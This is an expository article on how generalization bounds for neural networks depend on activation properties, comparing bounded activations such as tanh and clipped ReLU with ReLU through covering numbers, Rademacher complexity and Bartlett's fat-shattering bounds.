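# Bounded Activation Functions and ReLU in Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks

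## What is a generalization bound, and which properties of the activation function does it use?

A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. For a neural network, the proof must account for the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies to its weighted input. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), keeps every output between 0 and 1, while the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns max(0, z) and so has no upper limit. ReLU is among the most popular activations, but many proofs are easier for functions like the sigmoid.

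### Networks, losses and the gap between them

A feed-forward network passes a vector through a series of layers. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines each hidden layer as computing σ(Wx + b), where x is the vector from the previous layer, W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of biases and the activation σ acts on each coordinate separately. The output layer has the same form but omits σ. The depth L is the number of hidden layers, and the width is the number of units in the largest hidden layer. A network with three inputs, hidden layers of four, three and four units, and two outputs has depth three, width four and 57 adjustable parameters.

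A loss function scores each prediction against the correct answer. The training loss, or empirical risk, is the average score over the m training examples. The expected loss, or risk, is the average score over the unknown distribution that produces both the training examples and all later ones. The generalization gap is the expected loss minus the training loss.

For one fixed function, the gap is easy to control because the average of m independent scores is usually close to its expectation when m is large. But training chooses a function after seeing the data, because it scores well on them. A given fair coin has about a one in a thousand chance of landing heads ten times in a row. Among a thousand fair coins, the chance that at least one does so is about 62%, and anyone who judges that coin by its record will badly overestimate its chance of landing heads. Similarly, a training procedure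 that searches through many functions can pick one that scored well on the data partly by chance.

The usual remedy is to bound the largest gap over every function that training might return, such as all networks of one architecture with weights below some limit. Petersen and Zech require the bound to hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, for every data distribution, and to shrink to zero as m grows. Such a bound covers functions that no sensible training run would produce, which is one reason it tends to be large.

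### From one function to a whole class

The simplest proof starts with a single function whose loss always lies in an interval of length C. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, shows that the function's gap exceeds ε in absolute value with probability at most 2·exp(−2mε²/C²).

For a class of N functions, the probability that at least one of them has a gap above ε is at most the sum of the N separate probabilities. Mathematicians call this step a union bound. Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all N functions at once,

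gap ≤ C · √( (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. With C = 1, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.014 for a class of one function, 0.023 for a thousand functions and 0.030 for a million.

A class of neural networks is infinite, so the bound uses a covering number as N instead of the number of functions in the class. The covering number at distance ε is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within ε of one of them. For instance, the constant functions with values between −1 and 1 have covering number 10 at distance 0.1, with the constants −0.9, −0.7, …, 0.9 as the 10 functions.

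The last step is to pay for the approximation. Suppose that a network h lies within ε of a function g in the cover at every input, and that the loss changes by at most K times the change in the prediction. Then replacing h by g moves the expected loss by at most Kε and the training loss by at most Kε, so the gap of h exceeds the gap of g by at most 2Kε. The union bound handles every such g. In the version of Petersen and Zech, for predictions and labels between −Y and Y, the result is

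gap ≤ 4YK · √( (ln N(ε) + ln(2/δ)) / m ) + 2Kε,

where N(ε) is the covering number. A finer cover shrinks the second term and enlarges the first, and the person writing the proof may choose ε freely. Petersen and Zech take a power of 1/m.

It remains to find a cover for networks, and the most direct way is to lay a grid over the weights. If every weight lies between −B and B, and small changes in the weights cause small changes in the output, then a fine grid of weight settings yields a cover of the functions. Petersen and Zech derive in this way a cover whose logarithm is roughly

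P · ln(P/ε) + P · L · ln(2KBd)

for P parameters, depth L and width d, where K (at least 1) now limits how fast the activation can change. Apart from rounding, the number of parameters does most of the work here. This fits the general pattern that *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) describes, in which the logarithm of the covering number of a compact d-dimensional set grows like d·ln(1/ε).

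The argument requires that the activation σ change by at most K times the change in its input, and that |σ(z)| be at most K|z|. It does not require σ to be bounded, and ReLU satisfies both conditions with K = 1. The sigmoid fails the second condition because its value at zero is ½, so ½ must be subtracted from it before the theorem applies as stated. The theorem does assume that the network's final output stays between −1 and 1, but this is a condition on the output and the loss, and the hidden units can take any value.

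Such a bound is often useless in practice. For a network with one hidden layer of width 100, about 10,000 parameters and weights no larger than 1, trained on 60,000 examples, the formula gives a gap of at most about 7 when K = 1 in both the loss and the activation. A loss of this kind can vary by no more than about 2.8, so the bound rules nothing out and is called vacuous. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes bounds based on weight norms as generally vacuous for deep networks, and bounds based on the VC dimension (defined below) as intractable or vacuous. Comparisons between activations in this field therefore mostly concern how the bounds grow with width, depth and the size of the weights, and seldom concern error rates that anyone could rely on.

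### Random signs and covers at many scales

The bound from the grid argument grows with the number of parameters, even if the weights are tiny. Rademacher complexity can avoid this dependence by measuring how closely functions in the class can follow random signs. Each of the m sample points gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity is the expected value of the largest average of sign times output that any function in the class achieves. A class that can reproduce every pattern of signs on the sample has complexity 1. Linear functions with a weight vector of length at most W, on inputs of length at most X, have complexity at most XW/√m, which does not depend on the number of weights.

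The signs come from a comparison of two samples. One imagines a second sample of the same size and measures how far the two averages differ. Swapping a point of the first sample with its partner in the second changes nothing in distribution, and a random swap amounts to a random sign. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, wrote out the whole argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. If no loss exceeds b in absolute value, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class satisfies

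absolute gap ≤ 2 · (Rademacher complexity of the losses) + b · √( 2 ln(1/δ) / m ).

The bound includes b because replacing one training example can change the largest gap by at most 2b/m. The relevant range is again that of the loss.

Talagrand's contraction lemma then relates the complexity of the losses to that of the networks. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states the lemma for a function whose output changes by at most K times the change in its input. Applying such a function to the outputs of a class multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most K. Proofs for deep networks use similar inequalities to remove the activations one layer at a time.

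Covering numbers also limit Rademacher complexity, and here a refinement called chaining gives better rates than a single cover. Instead of one cover at one distance, the proof uses a sequence of covers, each at half the distance of the one before. It reaches a function by a rough approximation followed by smaller and smaller corrections. The many functions in the fine covers then cost little, because each of them contributes only a small correction. The result is Dudley's integral. In the form that Sonoda and colleagues verified, for the version of the complexity without absolute values,

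complexity ≤ 4ε + (12/√m) · ∫ √(ln N(u)) du, with u running from ε to c/2.

Here N(u) is the covering number at distance u, where distance is the root-mean-square difference on the sample, and c is the largest root-mean-square size of any function in the class. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) bounds deep networks using a close variant for functions with values between 0 and 1.

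Suppose that ln N(u) = A/u² for some constant A. A single cover then gives a bound that shrinks like m^(−1/2 · 1/2) = m^(−1/4), while chaining gives one that shrinks like m^(−1/2) times a logarithm. Because of the constant 12 in the chained bound, with A = 1 and c = 1 it becomes smaller than the single-cover bound only at about a million examples.

### Counting the points that a class can label

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, belongs to an older family of measures that count points. It is the largest number of points that a class of yes-or-no classifiers can label in every possible way. Classifiers that answer "yes" on one interval of the real line have VC dimension 2, because they can label two points in all four ways but cannot label the outer two of three points "yes" and the middle one "no". Classifiers that divide the plane with a line have VC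 dimension 3.

In both examples the VC dimension is close to the number of parameters, but it can be much larger. Petersen and Zech give the example of classifiers that output "yes" when sin(wx) is at least 0. This class has one parameter, w, and infinite VC dimension. Sine is bounded between −1 and 1, so using a bounded function in a classifier does not guarantee a finite VC dimension.

Most networks return real numbers, and for these the fat-shattering dimension replaces the VC dimension. It is the largest number of points, each with its own threshold, such that for every pattern of "above" and "below", some function in the class matches the pattern and clears each threshold by a margin γ. *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (2025) credits the notion to Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire. The class of constant functions with values between 0 and 1 has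 fat-shattering dimension 1 for margins up to ½ and 0 for larger ones. More generally, a class whose outputs all lie between −b and b has dimension 0 for margins above b.

*Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a class of bounded functions, the sample averages of all the functions approach their expectations together, up to an error of γ, exactly when the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale above γ. The paper defines the dimension with half of γ on each side of the threshold. If the dimension is finite at every positive scale, the logarithm of the covering number on m points grows no faster than ln m. For functions that take only the values 0 and 1, the dimension equals the VC dimension at scales below 1. The theorem again assumes that the output of the whole function is bounded, but it assumes nothing about what happens inside a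 network.

### Measuring the weights

Bounds that do not simply count parameters need some other way to express the size of a network, and most of them use norms of the weight matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take the matrix

( 3 0 )
( 0 4 )

The diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4 stretches the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 4, so its spectral norm is 4. Its Frobenius norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm and can be much smaller. For example, the identity matrix with 10,000 rows has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 100.

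The path norm is the sum, over every path from an input to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along that path. A network with one input, two hidden units, incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weights 3 and 4 has path norm 2·3 + 1·4 = 10.

Spectral norms also limit how sensitive a network is to its input. Luo and colleagues note that if the activation never stretches distances, the network's output changes by at most the product of the spectral norms times the change in the input. Three weight matrices with spectral norm 2 give a factor of 8, and twenty give a factor of about a million. In the grid cover, the weight limit B appeared inside a logarithm, so even a large B had little effect on the bound. In bounds built on norms, a product like this one usually multiplies the whole expression. An activation that caps the hidden values, whatever the weights, might be expected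 to help most in these bounds.

### Four properties of an activation

Discussions of "bounded" activations easily run together several properties that do different work in the proofs.

An activation function is bounded if all its outputs lie in one finite interval. It is Lipschitz continuous if, for some fixed K, its output changes by at most K times the change in its input. The smallest such K is its Lipschitz constant. Neither property implies the other. A step function that jumps from 0 to 1 is bounded but has no Lipschitz constant, while ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1 but no upper limit. The sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is ¼, which Luo and colleagues prove because earlier literature had given it as 1.

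An activation function is called smooth here, as is common in optimization, if it has a derivative everywhere and that derivative is Lipschitz. Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), is a rounded version of ReLU. Its derivative is the sigmoid, which has Lipschitz constant ¼. *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* (2020) lists this value for softplus but no such constant for ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero.

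Positive homogeneity means that σ(az) = aσ(z) for every a ≥ 0. *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2023) relies on this property and on a Lipschitz constant of 1, and ReLU has both. Because of positive homogeneity, doubling the weights and bias that enter a hidden unit and halving the weights that leave it does not change the network's function. The same change to a sigmoid unit would generally alter the function.

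The table also includes clipped ReLU, which equals ReLU for inputs up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs, and leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope a for negative inputs.

| Activation | Formula | Bounded range | Lipschitz constant | Smooth | Positively homogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | Yes, 0 to 1 | ¼ | Yes | No |
| Tanh | tanh(z) | Yes, −1 to 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
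| Softplus | ln(1 + eᶻ) | No | 1 | Yes | No |
| Clipped ReLU | min(1, max(0, z)) | Yes, 0 to 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Leaky ReLU | max(az, z), 0 < a < 1 | No | 1 | No | Yes |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | No | 1 | No | Yes |

All six functions are Lipschitz, so a proof that uses only this property applies to all of them, if necessary after subtracting the function's value at zero. Among the other three properties, positive homogeneity rules out both boundedness and smoothness for any useful activation. Multiplying the input of a positively homogeneous function by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the function is unbounded unless it is zero everywhere. Its graph consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero, so it can be smooth only if it is a single straight line, which is of no use as an activation.

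Sigmoid and ReLU differ in range, smoothness and homogeneity, so comparing networks that use them cannot by itself show that the bounded range causes a difference. Softplus, which is smooth but unbounded, and clipped ReLU, which is bounded but not smooth, are more informative cases.

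## Why is a network with bounded activations easier to cover?

The grid argument in the previous section depends on an estimate of how much the output can change when the weights change slightly. The less sensitive the output is to the weights, the coarser the grid can be and the smaller the cover. A bounded activation function improves this estimate only by limiting the size of the vector that enters each layer.

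### Swapping one layer at a time

Let f and g be two networks of the same shape, without biases. f has weight matrices W₁, …, Wₙ and g has V₁, …, Vₙ, so each network has n − 1 hidden layers. Both apply the same activation σ after every matrix except the last, and σ has Lipschitz constant 1, as ReLU and tanh do. For an input x, let x₀ = x and let xₗ be the output of hidden layer l in g.

We can compare f(x) with g(x) by replacing the matrices of g with those of f one at a time. We first replace Vₙ with Wₙ at the output end, then Vₙ₋₁ with Wₙ₋₁, and so on down to the first layer. Each of the n replacements changes the output a little, and the total change is at most the sum of these changes.

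Consider the step that replaces Vₗ with Wₗ. The layers below still have the matrices of g, so the vector that enters layer l is xₗ₋₁ both before and after the step. The replacement therefore changes the weighted input of layer l by (Wₗ − Vₗ)xₗ₋₁. The length of this vector is at most ‖Wₗ − Vₗ‖ · ‖xₗ₋₁‖, where the double bars stand for the spectral norm of a matrix or the length of a vector. The change then passes up through layers that already have the matrices of f. The activation cannot lengthen it, because σ has Lipschitz constant 1, and each matrix stretches it by at most its spectral norm. Adding up the steps gives the layer-swapping inequality:

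‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ Σₗ (‖Wₗ₊₁‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖) · ‖Wₗ − Vₗ‖ · ‖xₗ₋₁‖,

with l running from 1 to n. (For l = n there are no matrices above, and the product in brackets is 1.)

Each term is the product of the stretch of the layers above, the change in the weights and the length of the input to the layer. The only property of σ that the derivation uses is its Lipschitz constant, so the range of σ can matter only through the last factor, ‖xₗ₋₁‖.

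### How long can the input to a layer be?

ReLU has value 0 at 0 and Lipschitz constant 1, so |σ(z)| is never larger than |z|. A hidden layer's output is then no longer than its weighted input, and it follows that

‖xₗ₋₁‖ ≤ ‖V₁‖ · … · ‖Vₗ₋₁‖ · ‖x‖.

Tanh satisfies the same bound for the same reason. Every output of a tanh unit also lies between −1 and 1, so the output vector of a hidden layer with d units has length at most √d, whatever the weights are. For tanh, we can use the smaller of the two limits.

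Suppose a network has ten weight matrices, each with spectral norm 2, hidden layers of 100 units, and an input of length 1. The input to the last layer can then be as long as 2⁹ = 512 with ReLU, but no longer than √100 = 10 with tanh.

A real network can come close to both figures. Suppose the input has 100 coordinates, all equal to 0.1, and every weight in the first nine matrices is 0.02. Each of these matrices has spectral norm 2. With ReLU, every hidden layer doubles all the coordinates, so the vector entering the last layer has length exactly 512. With tanh, the length levels off at about 9.6, and with clipped ReLU it is exactly 10 from the fourth hidden layer on. Clipped ReLU has the same Lipschitz constant as ReLU and the same value at zero, so the difference between 512 and 10 is due only to its bounded range.

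The other large factor, the product of the norms above the layer, is the same for both kinds of activation. The table covers some of the ten layers. Its last two columns multiply the stretch above each layer by the limit on that layer's input, which shows how strongly the output can respond to a change in the layer's weights.

| Layer | Stretch of the layers above | Longest input, ReLU | Limit on input, tanh | Sensitivity, ReLU | Sensitivity, tanh |
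|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 1 | 1 | 512 | 512 |
| 4 | 64 | 8 | 8 | 512 | 512 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 10 | 512 | 320 |
| 7 | 8 | 64 | 10 | 512 | 80 |
| 9 | 2 | 256 | 10 | 512 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 512 | 10 | 512 | 10 |

For ReLU, the sensitivity is 512 in every layer, because the other nine matrices each contribute a factor of 2. For tanh, it is much smaller near the output but no smaller in the first four layers. If all ten matrices change by the same small amount, the output changes by at most 5,120 times that amount for ReLU and 2,678 times for tanh. The bounded range therefore reduces the sensitivity by a factor of 51 in the last layer, but reduces the limit for the whole network by a factor of less than 2.

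A tanh network whose hidden values are stuck near 1 cannot amplify a change much through nine layers, because tanh is almost flat there and changes in its input have little effect. But near zero, tanh has slope almost 1 and passes small changes on nearly in full. The Lipschitz constant depends only on the function's steepest slope, so an estimate based on it is no smaller when the hidden values lie in the flat parts.

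The cap of √d also helps only when the lower layers could produce a vector longer than that. If every spectral norm is at most 1 and the input is no longer than √d, the cap has no effect. The cap gets weaker as the network gets wider. With 10,000 units per layer it would be 100 instead of 10, and in the example it would help only from the eighth layer up.

The sigmoid's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the cap of √d applies to it too, even though its value at zero is ½. Its Lipschitz constant is ¼, so each activation above a layer also divides the stretch by 4. In the example, the stretch above the first layer falls from 512 to 1/512. This drop comes from the sigmoid's gentle slope rather than its boundedness, since the unbounded function ¼ · max(0, z) gives the same drop. Much of the gain is also a matter of scale. Because tanh(z) = 2 · sigmoid(2z) − 1, any tanh network can be rewritten as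 a sigmoid network with biases, in which the matrices between hidden layers are four times as large and cancel the factors of ¼. It is clearer to compare ReLU with tanh or clipped ReLU, because all three have Lipschitz constant 1.

### From a grid of weights to a cover

The layer-swapping inequality shows how fine a grid has to be. Suppose the ten-layer network has 100 inputs and one output, and hence 90,100 weights. We want to cover the class of all such networks whose matrices have spectral norm at most 2, to within distance 0.1 on all inputs of length at most 1. Each of the ten layers may then contribute 0.01 to the error.

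No weight can exceed 2 in absolute value, because no weight matrix has spectral norm above 2. We divide the interval from −2 to 2 into cells of width s, where s may differ from layer to layer. Choosing one cell for each weight defines a small box of weight settings. From every box that contains a network of the class, we put one such network into the cover. Any other network of the class in the same box differs from it by at most s in each weight. For a matrix with 10,000 weights, the difference has Frobenius norm at most 100s, and its spectral norm is no larger.

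For ReLU, the sensitivity is 512, so s must satisfy 512 · 100s ≤ 0.01. This makes s about 0.0000002, and each weight needs about 20 million cells. Each of these weights therefore adds the natural logarithm of 20 million, about 16.8, to the logarithm of the covering number. In the ninth layer of a tanh network, the sensitivity is 20 instead of 512, so each weight needs about 800,000 cells and adds 13.6.

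The factor of 51.2 between inputs of length 512 and 10 therefore adds ln 51.2 ≈ 3.9 to the logarithm of the cover's size for each weight in the last layer. The increase is smaller in earlier layers, and there is none in the first four. Over all the weights, the logarithm is about 1.52 million for ReLU and about 1.42 million for tanh, which is 6% lower.

The generalization bound grows with the square root of this logarithm, so its main term is only about 3% smaller for tanh than for ReLU. With this cover, the bound of Petersen and Zech falls below 1 at about 38 million examples for ReLU and 36 million for tanh, assuming a loss with Lipschitz constant 1 and outputs clipped to [−1, 1]. Both sample sizes are hundreds of times the number of weights, and neither bound is likely to be useful in practice.

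### Published covers for ReLU and for general activations

Petersen and Zech derive their cover from a similar inequality, but they change one weight at a time and measure vectors by their largest coordinate. One lemma limits how much the layers above the changed weight can amplify the change. Another limits the hidden values. If no weight or bias exceeds B (at least 1), no layer is wider than d, and the inputs lie between −1 and 1, then the outputs of hidden layer l are at most (2KBd)ˡ in absolute value, where K ≥ 1 limits how fast the activation can change. Together, the lemmas show that changing each of the P parameters by at most δ changes the output of a network with L hidden layers by at most (2KBd)ᴸ · P · δ.

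If the activation took values only between −1 and 1, the limit on the hidden values could be 1. But a change to a first-layer weight would still pass through L more layers, which together could amplify it by a factor of up to (KBd)ᴸ. Since Petersen and Zech use the same grid spacing for every weight, the first layer determines the spacing for all of them. A bounded activation would therefore reduce their estimate only by a factor of 2ᴸ⁻¹, which comes only from the biases.

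Other recent proofs have the same two parts. *Sample complexity bounds for categorical Markov random fields via Discrete Diffusions* (2026) treats networks that share weights. It first bounds the hidden values and then shows that j consecutive hidden layers stretch distances by at most the j-th power of the product of the width and the weight limit. *Federated Ensemble Learning with Progressive Model Personalization* (2026) has a version for any Lipschitz activation if no weight or bias exceeds a fixed size.

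An explicit formula appears in *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026). For depth L, width M, input dimension q and weights of size at most B, the logarithm of the covering number at distance ε is at most

2(L + q)M² · ln( 4ᴸ⁺¹ · q · (KM)ᴸ · Bᴸ⁺¹ / ε ),

where K is the Lipschitz constant of the activation or 1, whichever is larger. The activation need not be 0 at 0, as long as B is large enough compared with its value there. For the sigmoid, any B of at least 1 will do. The formula does not contain the range of the activation at all, so it gives tanh and ReLU exactly the same covering number.

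*Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2023) weakens the condition on the activation further. The activation only has to be Lipschitz on the interval that the hidden values can reach, which the paper bounds using the weights, the widths and the activations in earlier layers. For example, the square function z² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole real line, but it has the constant 2R on the interval from −R to R. A bounded activation could help indirectly. If one layer's outputs stay between −1 and 1, the next layer's weighted inputs stay within a known interval, which limits how steep that layer's activation can get. This doesn't help with ReLU or tanh, because their slopes never exceed 1.

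Shen also reduces the cover by removing duplicates. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. For a layer of d units, this lets Shen divide the bound on the covering number by d!, the number of possible orders. For 128 units, d! is about 10²¹⁵. The argument works for every activation function.

A further reduction works for ReLU but not for sigmoid or tanh. Because ReLU is positively homogeneous, one can rescale each hidden unit until one of its incoming parameters reaches the limit B, and that parameter no longer needs a grid of its own. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, use this to save one parameter per hidden unit. For a fully connected network with P parameters, H hidden units in layers of widths d₁, …, d_L, and inputs of dimension d₀, they prove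 that the covering number is at most

(C/ε)ᴾ⁻ᴴ / (d₁! · … · d_L!), with C = 12(L + 1) · R · (2B)ᴸ⁺² · d₀ · d₁ · … · d_L.

Here R is the larger of 1 and the largest absolute value of any input coordinate. Deng and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that no cover can have an exponent smaller than P − H.

In a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, at ε = 0.01, the smaller exponent reduces the bound by a further factor of 10²⁵⁶. The relative saving is small in wide, deep networks. Deng and colleagues put it at about 1/(d + 1) of the exponent for constant width d, or about 1% at width 100. That is less than the 6% saved by the range of tanh in the example, but it applies to ReLU, which is unbounded. Shen describes a weaker symmetry for tanh, in which reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights does not change the function. This could save roughly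 a factor of 2 per unit, which is far too little to lower the exponent.

### Inside or outside the logarithm

In all the parameter-counting covers above, the size of the hidden values appears inside a logarithm. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) gives a clear example. It studies how to choose good answers after seeing only correct examples, without observing rewards, and one of its results concerns rewards that a ReLU network computes. Dewasurendra applies the layer-swapping inequality to networks without biases, with n matrices of spectral norm at most S and inputs of length at most R. If we treat all the weights as a single vector, changing them changes the output by at most R · Sⁿ⁻¹ · √n times the length of the change.

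If the rewards lie between 0 and G and the vector of P weights has length at most B, the learner's total loss over any number of rounds is at most

G · ( P · [ log₂(1 + 4BR · Sⁿ⁻¹ · √n / G) + 3 ] + 2 ).

If the limit S rises from 2 to 4 in a network with ten matrices, the product S⁹ becomes 512 times as large, but the expression in square brackets grows by at most 9.

Nong and Ledent (2026) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* that bounds based on norms alone behave very differently. For instance, the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky multiplies the length of the input by the spectral norms of all the layers and divides by √m, where m is the number of examples.

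In the ten-layer example with matrices of spectral norm 1, doubling all the weights multiplies the product of the norms, and therefore the norm-based bound, by 1,024. Because this bound shrinks like 1/√m, offsetting the increase takes about a million times as many examples. In the grid cover for ReLU, a typical weight's contribution to the logarithm of the cover's size rises only from 9.9 to 16.8, so 1.7 times as many examples are enough. The parameter-counting bound is thus far less sensitive to the norms, but it counts all 90,100 weights even if most of them are tiny.

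Nong and Ledent also handle the cases between these extremes. They split each weight matrix into a few large entries, which they cover by counting parameters, and many small ones, which they cover using norms. A number p between 0 and 1 sets the balance, and it can differ between layers and be chosen after training. As p approaches 0, the bound depends only on the number of nonzero weights, apart from logarithms and depth terms.

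Their first theorem contains, for each layer, the product of the spectral norms of all the other layers. A refined version keeps the product over the layers above the given layer, as the layer-swapping inequality does, but replaces the product over the layers below with the greatest length of the given layer's input on the training data. For tanh, this length cannot exceed √d. For ReLU, it may also be small, but this is not guaranteed before training.

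If all layers use the same p, scaling every input length by t multiplies the main term of the refined bound by t raised to the power p/(p + 2). For t = 51.2, this factor is 3.7 at p = 1 and 2.2 at p = ½, and it approaches 1 as p approaches 0. In a bound proportional to the input lengths, the factor would be 51.2.

Nong and Ledent tested their bounds on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Each network had three convolutional layers and five fully connected layers, with widths between 400 and 1,000. Replacing the products of norms with the measured lengths raised the values of p that gave the best bounds, so norms became more useful relative to counting once the hidden vectors had a better limit on their size. This suggests that limiting the hidden values helps norm-based bounds more than bounds based on counting, although Nong and Ledent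 concede that their bounds remain vacuous for large, deep networks.

Even there, the cap on tanh does not help much if the proof uses the layer-swapping inequality. In the example, the sensitivity to the first matrix is still 512, so the norms of all the layers above it multiply the bound. Removing the hidden weights from the bound requires building the cover differently, without counting parameters.

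## How can a bounded activation remove hidden weights from the bound?

*For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (Bartlett, 1996) built such a cover for networks with bounded activations. For a network with one hidden layer, the resulting bound depends on the number of inputs and the sum of the absolute output weights, but not on the number of hidden units or the size of their incoming weights. The full version of the work, *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (Bartlett, 1998), noted that earlier theory had suggested that a network with twice as many adjustable parameters needs at least twice as many training examples.

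Bartlett uses "sigmoid unit" for any unit that computes σ(w·x), where w is the unit's weight vector and σ is a fixed function that is bounded and Lipschitz, but not necessarily smooth. Tanh and clipped ReLU qualify, but ReLU and softplus do not because they are unbounded.

### Counting only confident answers

The result concerns classifiers that answer "yes" or "no" according to the sign of the network's output. A training example counts as an error if the sign is wrong or if the output lies less than γ from zero. Bartlett proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

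error rate on new data < share of training examples counted as errors + √( (2/m) · [ D · ln(50em/D) · log₂(1250m) + ln(4/δ) ] ),

where m is the number of training examples and D is the fat-shattering dimension of the class at margin γ/16. Training for a small squared error keeps the first term small. If the labels are −1 and 1 and the average squared error is 0.01, then at most 4% of the examples can count as errors at γ = ½.

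The proof clips the network's output to [−γ, γ], so this step also works for ReLU networks. The range of the hidden units affects only the size of D.

### Replacing a million units with a few hundred

To bound D, Bartlett uses a lemma that Andrew Barron attributes to Bernard Maurey. Suppose f is a weighted average of any number of functions, each with root-mean-square size at most b on the sample. Then for every k, we can choose k of these functions, with repeats allowed, whose unweighted average is within b/√k of f in root-mean-square distance.

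The proof draws the k functions at random, using the weights of the average as probabilities. Each draw has expected value f, and the average of k independent draws has an expected squared error of at most b²/k. At least one possible set of k draws must have a squared error no larger than the expected one, and these are the desired k functions. For instance, 100 tanh units can approximate any weighted average of tanh units to within 0.1, however many units the average contains.

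An output unit computes a weighted sum rather than an average, and some of its weights may be negative. Suppose the absolute values of the output weights add up to at most A, and every hidden unit has values between −M/2 and M/2. We can treat a negative weight on a unit as a positive weight on the unit's negative. If the weights then add up to less than A, we can assign the remainder to the zero function. The sum is then A times a weighted average, so k units approximate it to within AM/(2√k).

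This leads directly to a cover. To come within γ of the network's output, we allow an error of γ/2 for Maurey's lemma, which requires k = A²M²/γ² units, rounded up. We then replace each of these units with the nearest member of a cover for single units, at distance γ/(2A), and this adds at most another γ/2. If the cover for single units has N members, there are at most Nᵏ ways to choose k of them. The logarithm of the covering number for the whole network is therefore at most

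k · ln N, with k = A²M²/γ².

k does not depend on the actual number of hidden units. With tanh units (M = 2), A = 5 and γ = ½, k is 400 for a network of any width.

Bartlett's second theorem turns this argument into a statement about dimensions. If the hidden functions have fat-shattering dimension d at margin γ/(32A), then their weighted sums have a dimension of at most

c · (M²A²d/γ²) · log₂(MAd/γ)

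at margin γ, for some constant c. The range M enters squared, because it sets how many functions Maurey's lemma needs.

The size of the hidden weights drops out at the last step. Linear functions of n inputs have a fat-shattering dimension of at most n at every margin, however large their weights are, and applying a fixed Lipschitz function changes the dimension by no more than a constant factor. Thus d is about n, and for networks with one hidden layer the dimension at margin γ is about

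A²n/γ²,

apart from constants and logarithms. This is also the number of incoming weights in a hidden layer of A²/γ² units. In effect, the ratio of A to γ takes the place of the square root of the width.

With 100 inputs, A = 5 and γ = ½, the formula gives 10,000. The error bound uses the formula at margin γ/16, which gives 2.56 million. If we set the unknown constant and the logarithms in the dimension to 1, the last term of the error bound falls below 100% at about 2.5 billion examples. This number is far too large to be useful, but it doesn't depend on the number of hidden units.

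For one hidden layer, the Lipschitz condition is unnecessary. Bartlett's theorem applies even when each hidden unit outputs one of two values depending on the sign of its weighted input. Such a unit computes a step function, which has no Lipschitz constant, but the theorem still holds because the unit has a bounded range and its class has a finite dimension. Leonid Gurvits and Pascal Koiran had earlier studied these units and obtained a dimension of about A²n²/γ², which Bartlett's theorem improves by roughly a factor of n. In deeper networks, however, a step function could turn arbitrarily small differences in one layer into differences of 1 in the next.

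Bartlett also gives a version for networks with many inputs. If the absolute values of the weights entering each hidden unit also add up to at most A, and no input exceeds B in absolute value, the dimension is about B²A⁶ · ln n/γ⁴. In the example, with B = 1, this is smaller than A²n/γ² only when the network has more than roughly 25,000 inputs.

Combined with a general learning theorem, the same dimension also gives a sample size for networks that predict real values under squared loss. This sample size grows like 1/ε⁴, where ε is the allowed excess loss. In *Neural Network Learning*, Anthony and Bartlett (2009) describe an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of any width and limited weights. It needs only about as many examples as the dimension at margin ε, which grows like 1/ε².

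### Deeper networks

For deeper networks, Bartlett applies the theorem once for each further layer. Let ℓ be the number of layers of units, including the output unit, and suppose that the absolute weights entering each unit beyond the first layer add up to at most A. The dimension is then at most about

n · (cA)^(ℓ(ℓ−1)) / γ^(2(ℓ−1)).

There is still no limit on the number of units or on the weights of the first layer, but the exponent of A grows with the square of the depth because the approximation must get finer at each layer down. To come within γ at the top, the layer below must be approximated to within about γ/A, the next one to within γ/A², and so on. By Maurey's lemma, this takes about A²/γ² functions at the top, A⁴/γ² one layer down and A⁶/γ² below that. The exponents of A, which are 2, 4, …, 2(ℓ − 1), add up to ℓ(ℓ − 1).

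With c = 1, A = 2, γ = ½ and 100 inputs, the formula gives 1,600 for one hidden layer and about 27 billion for four.

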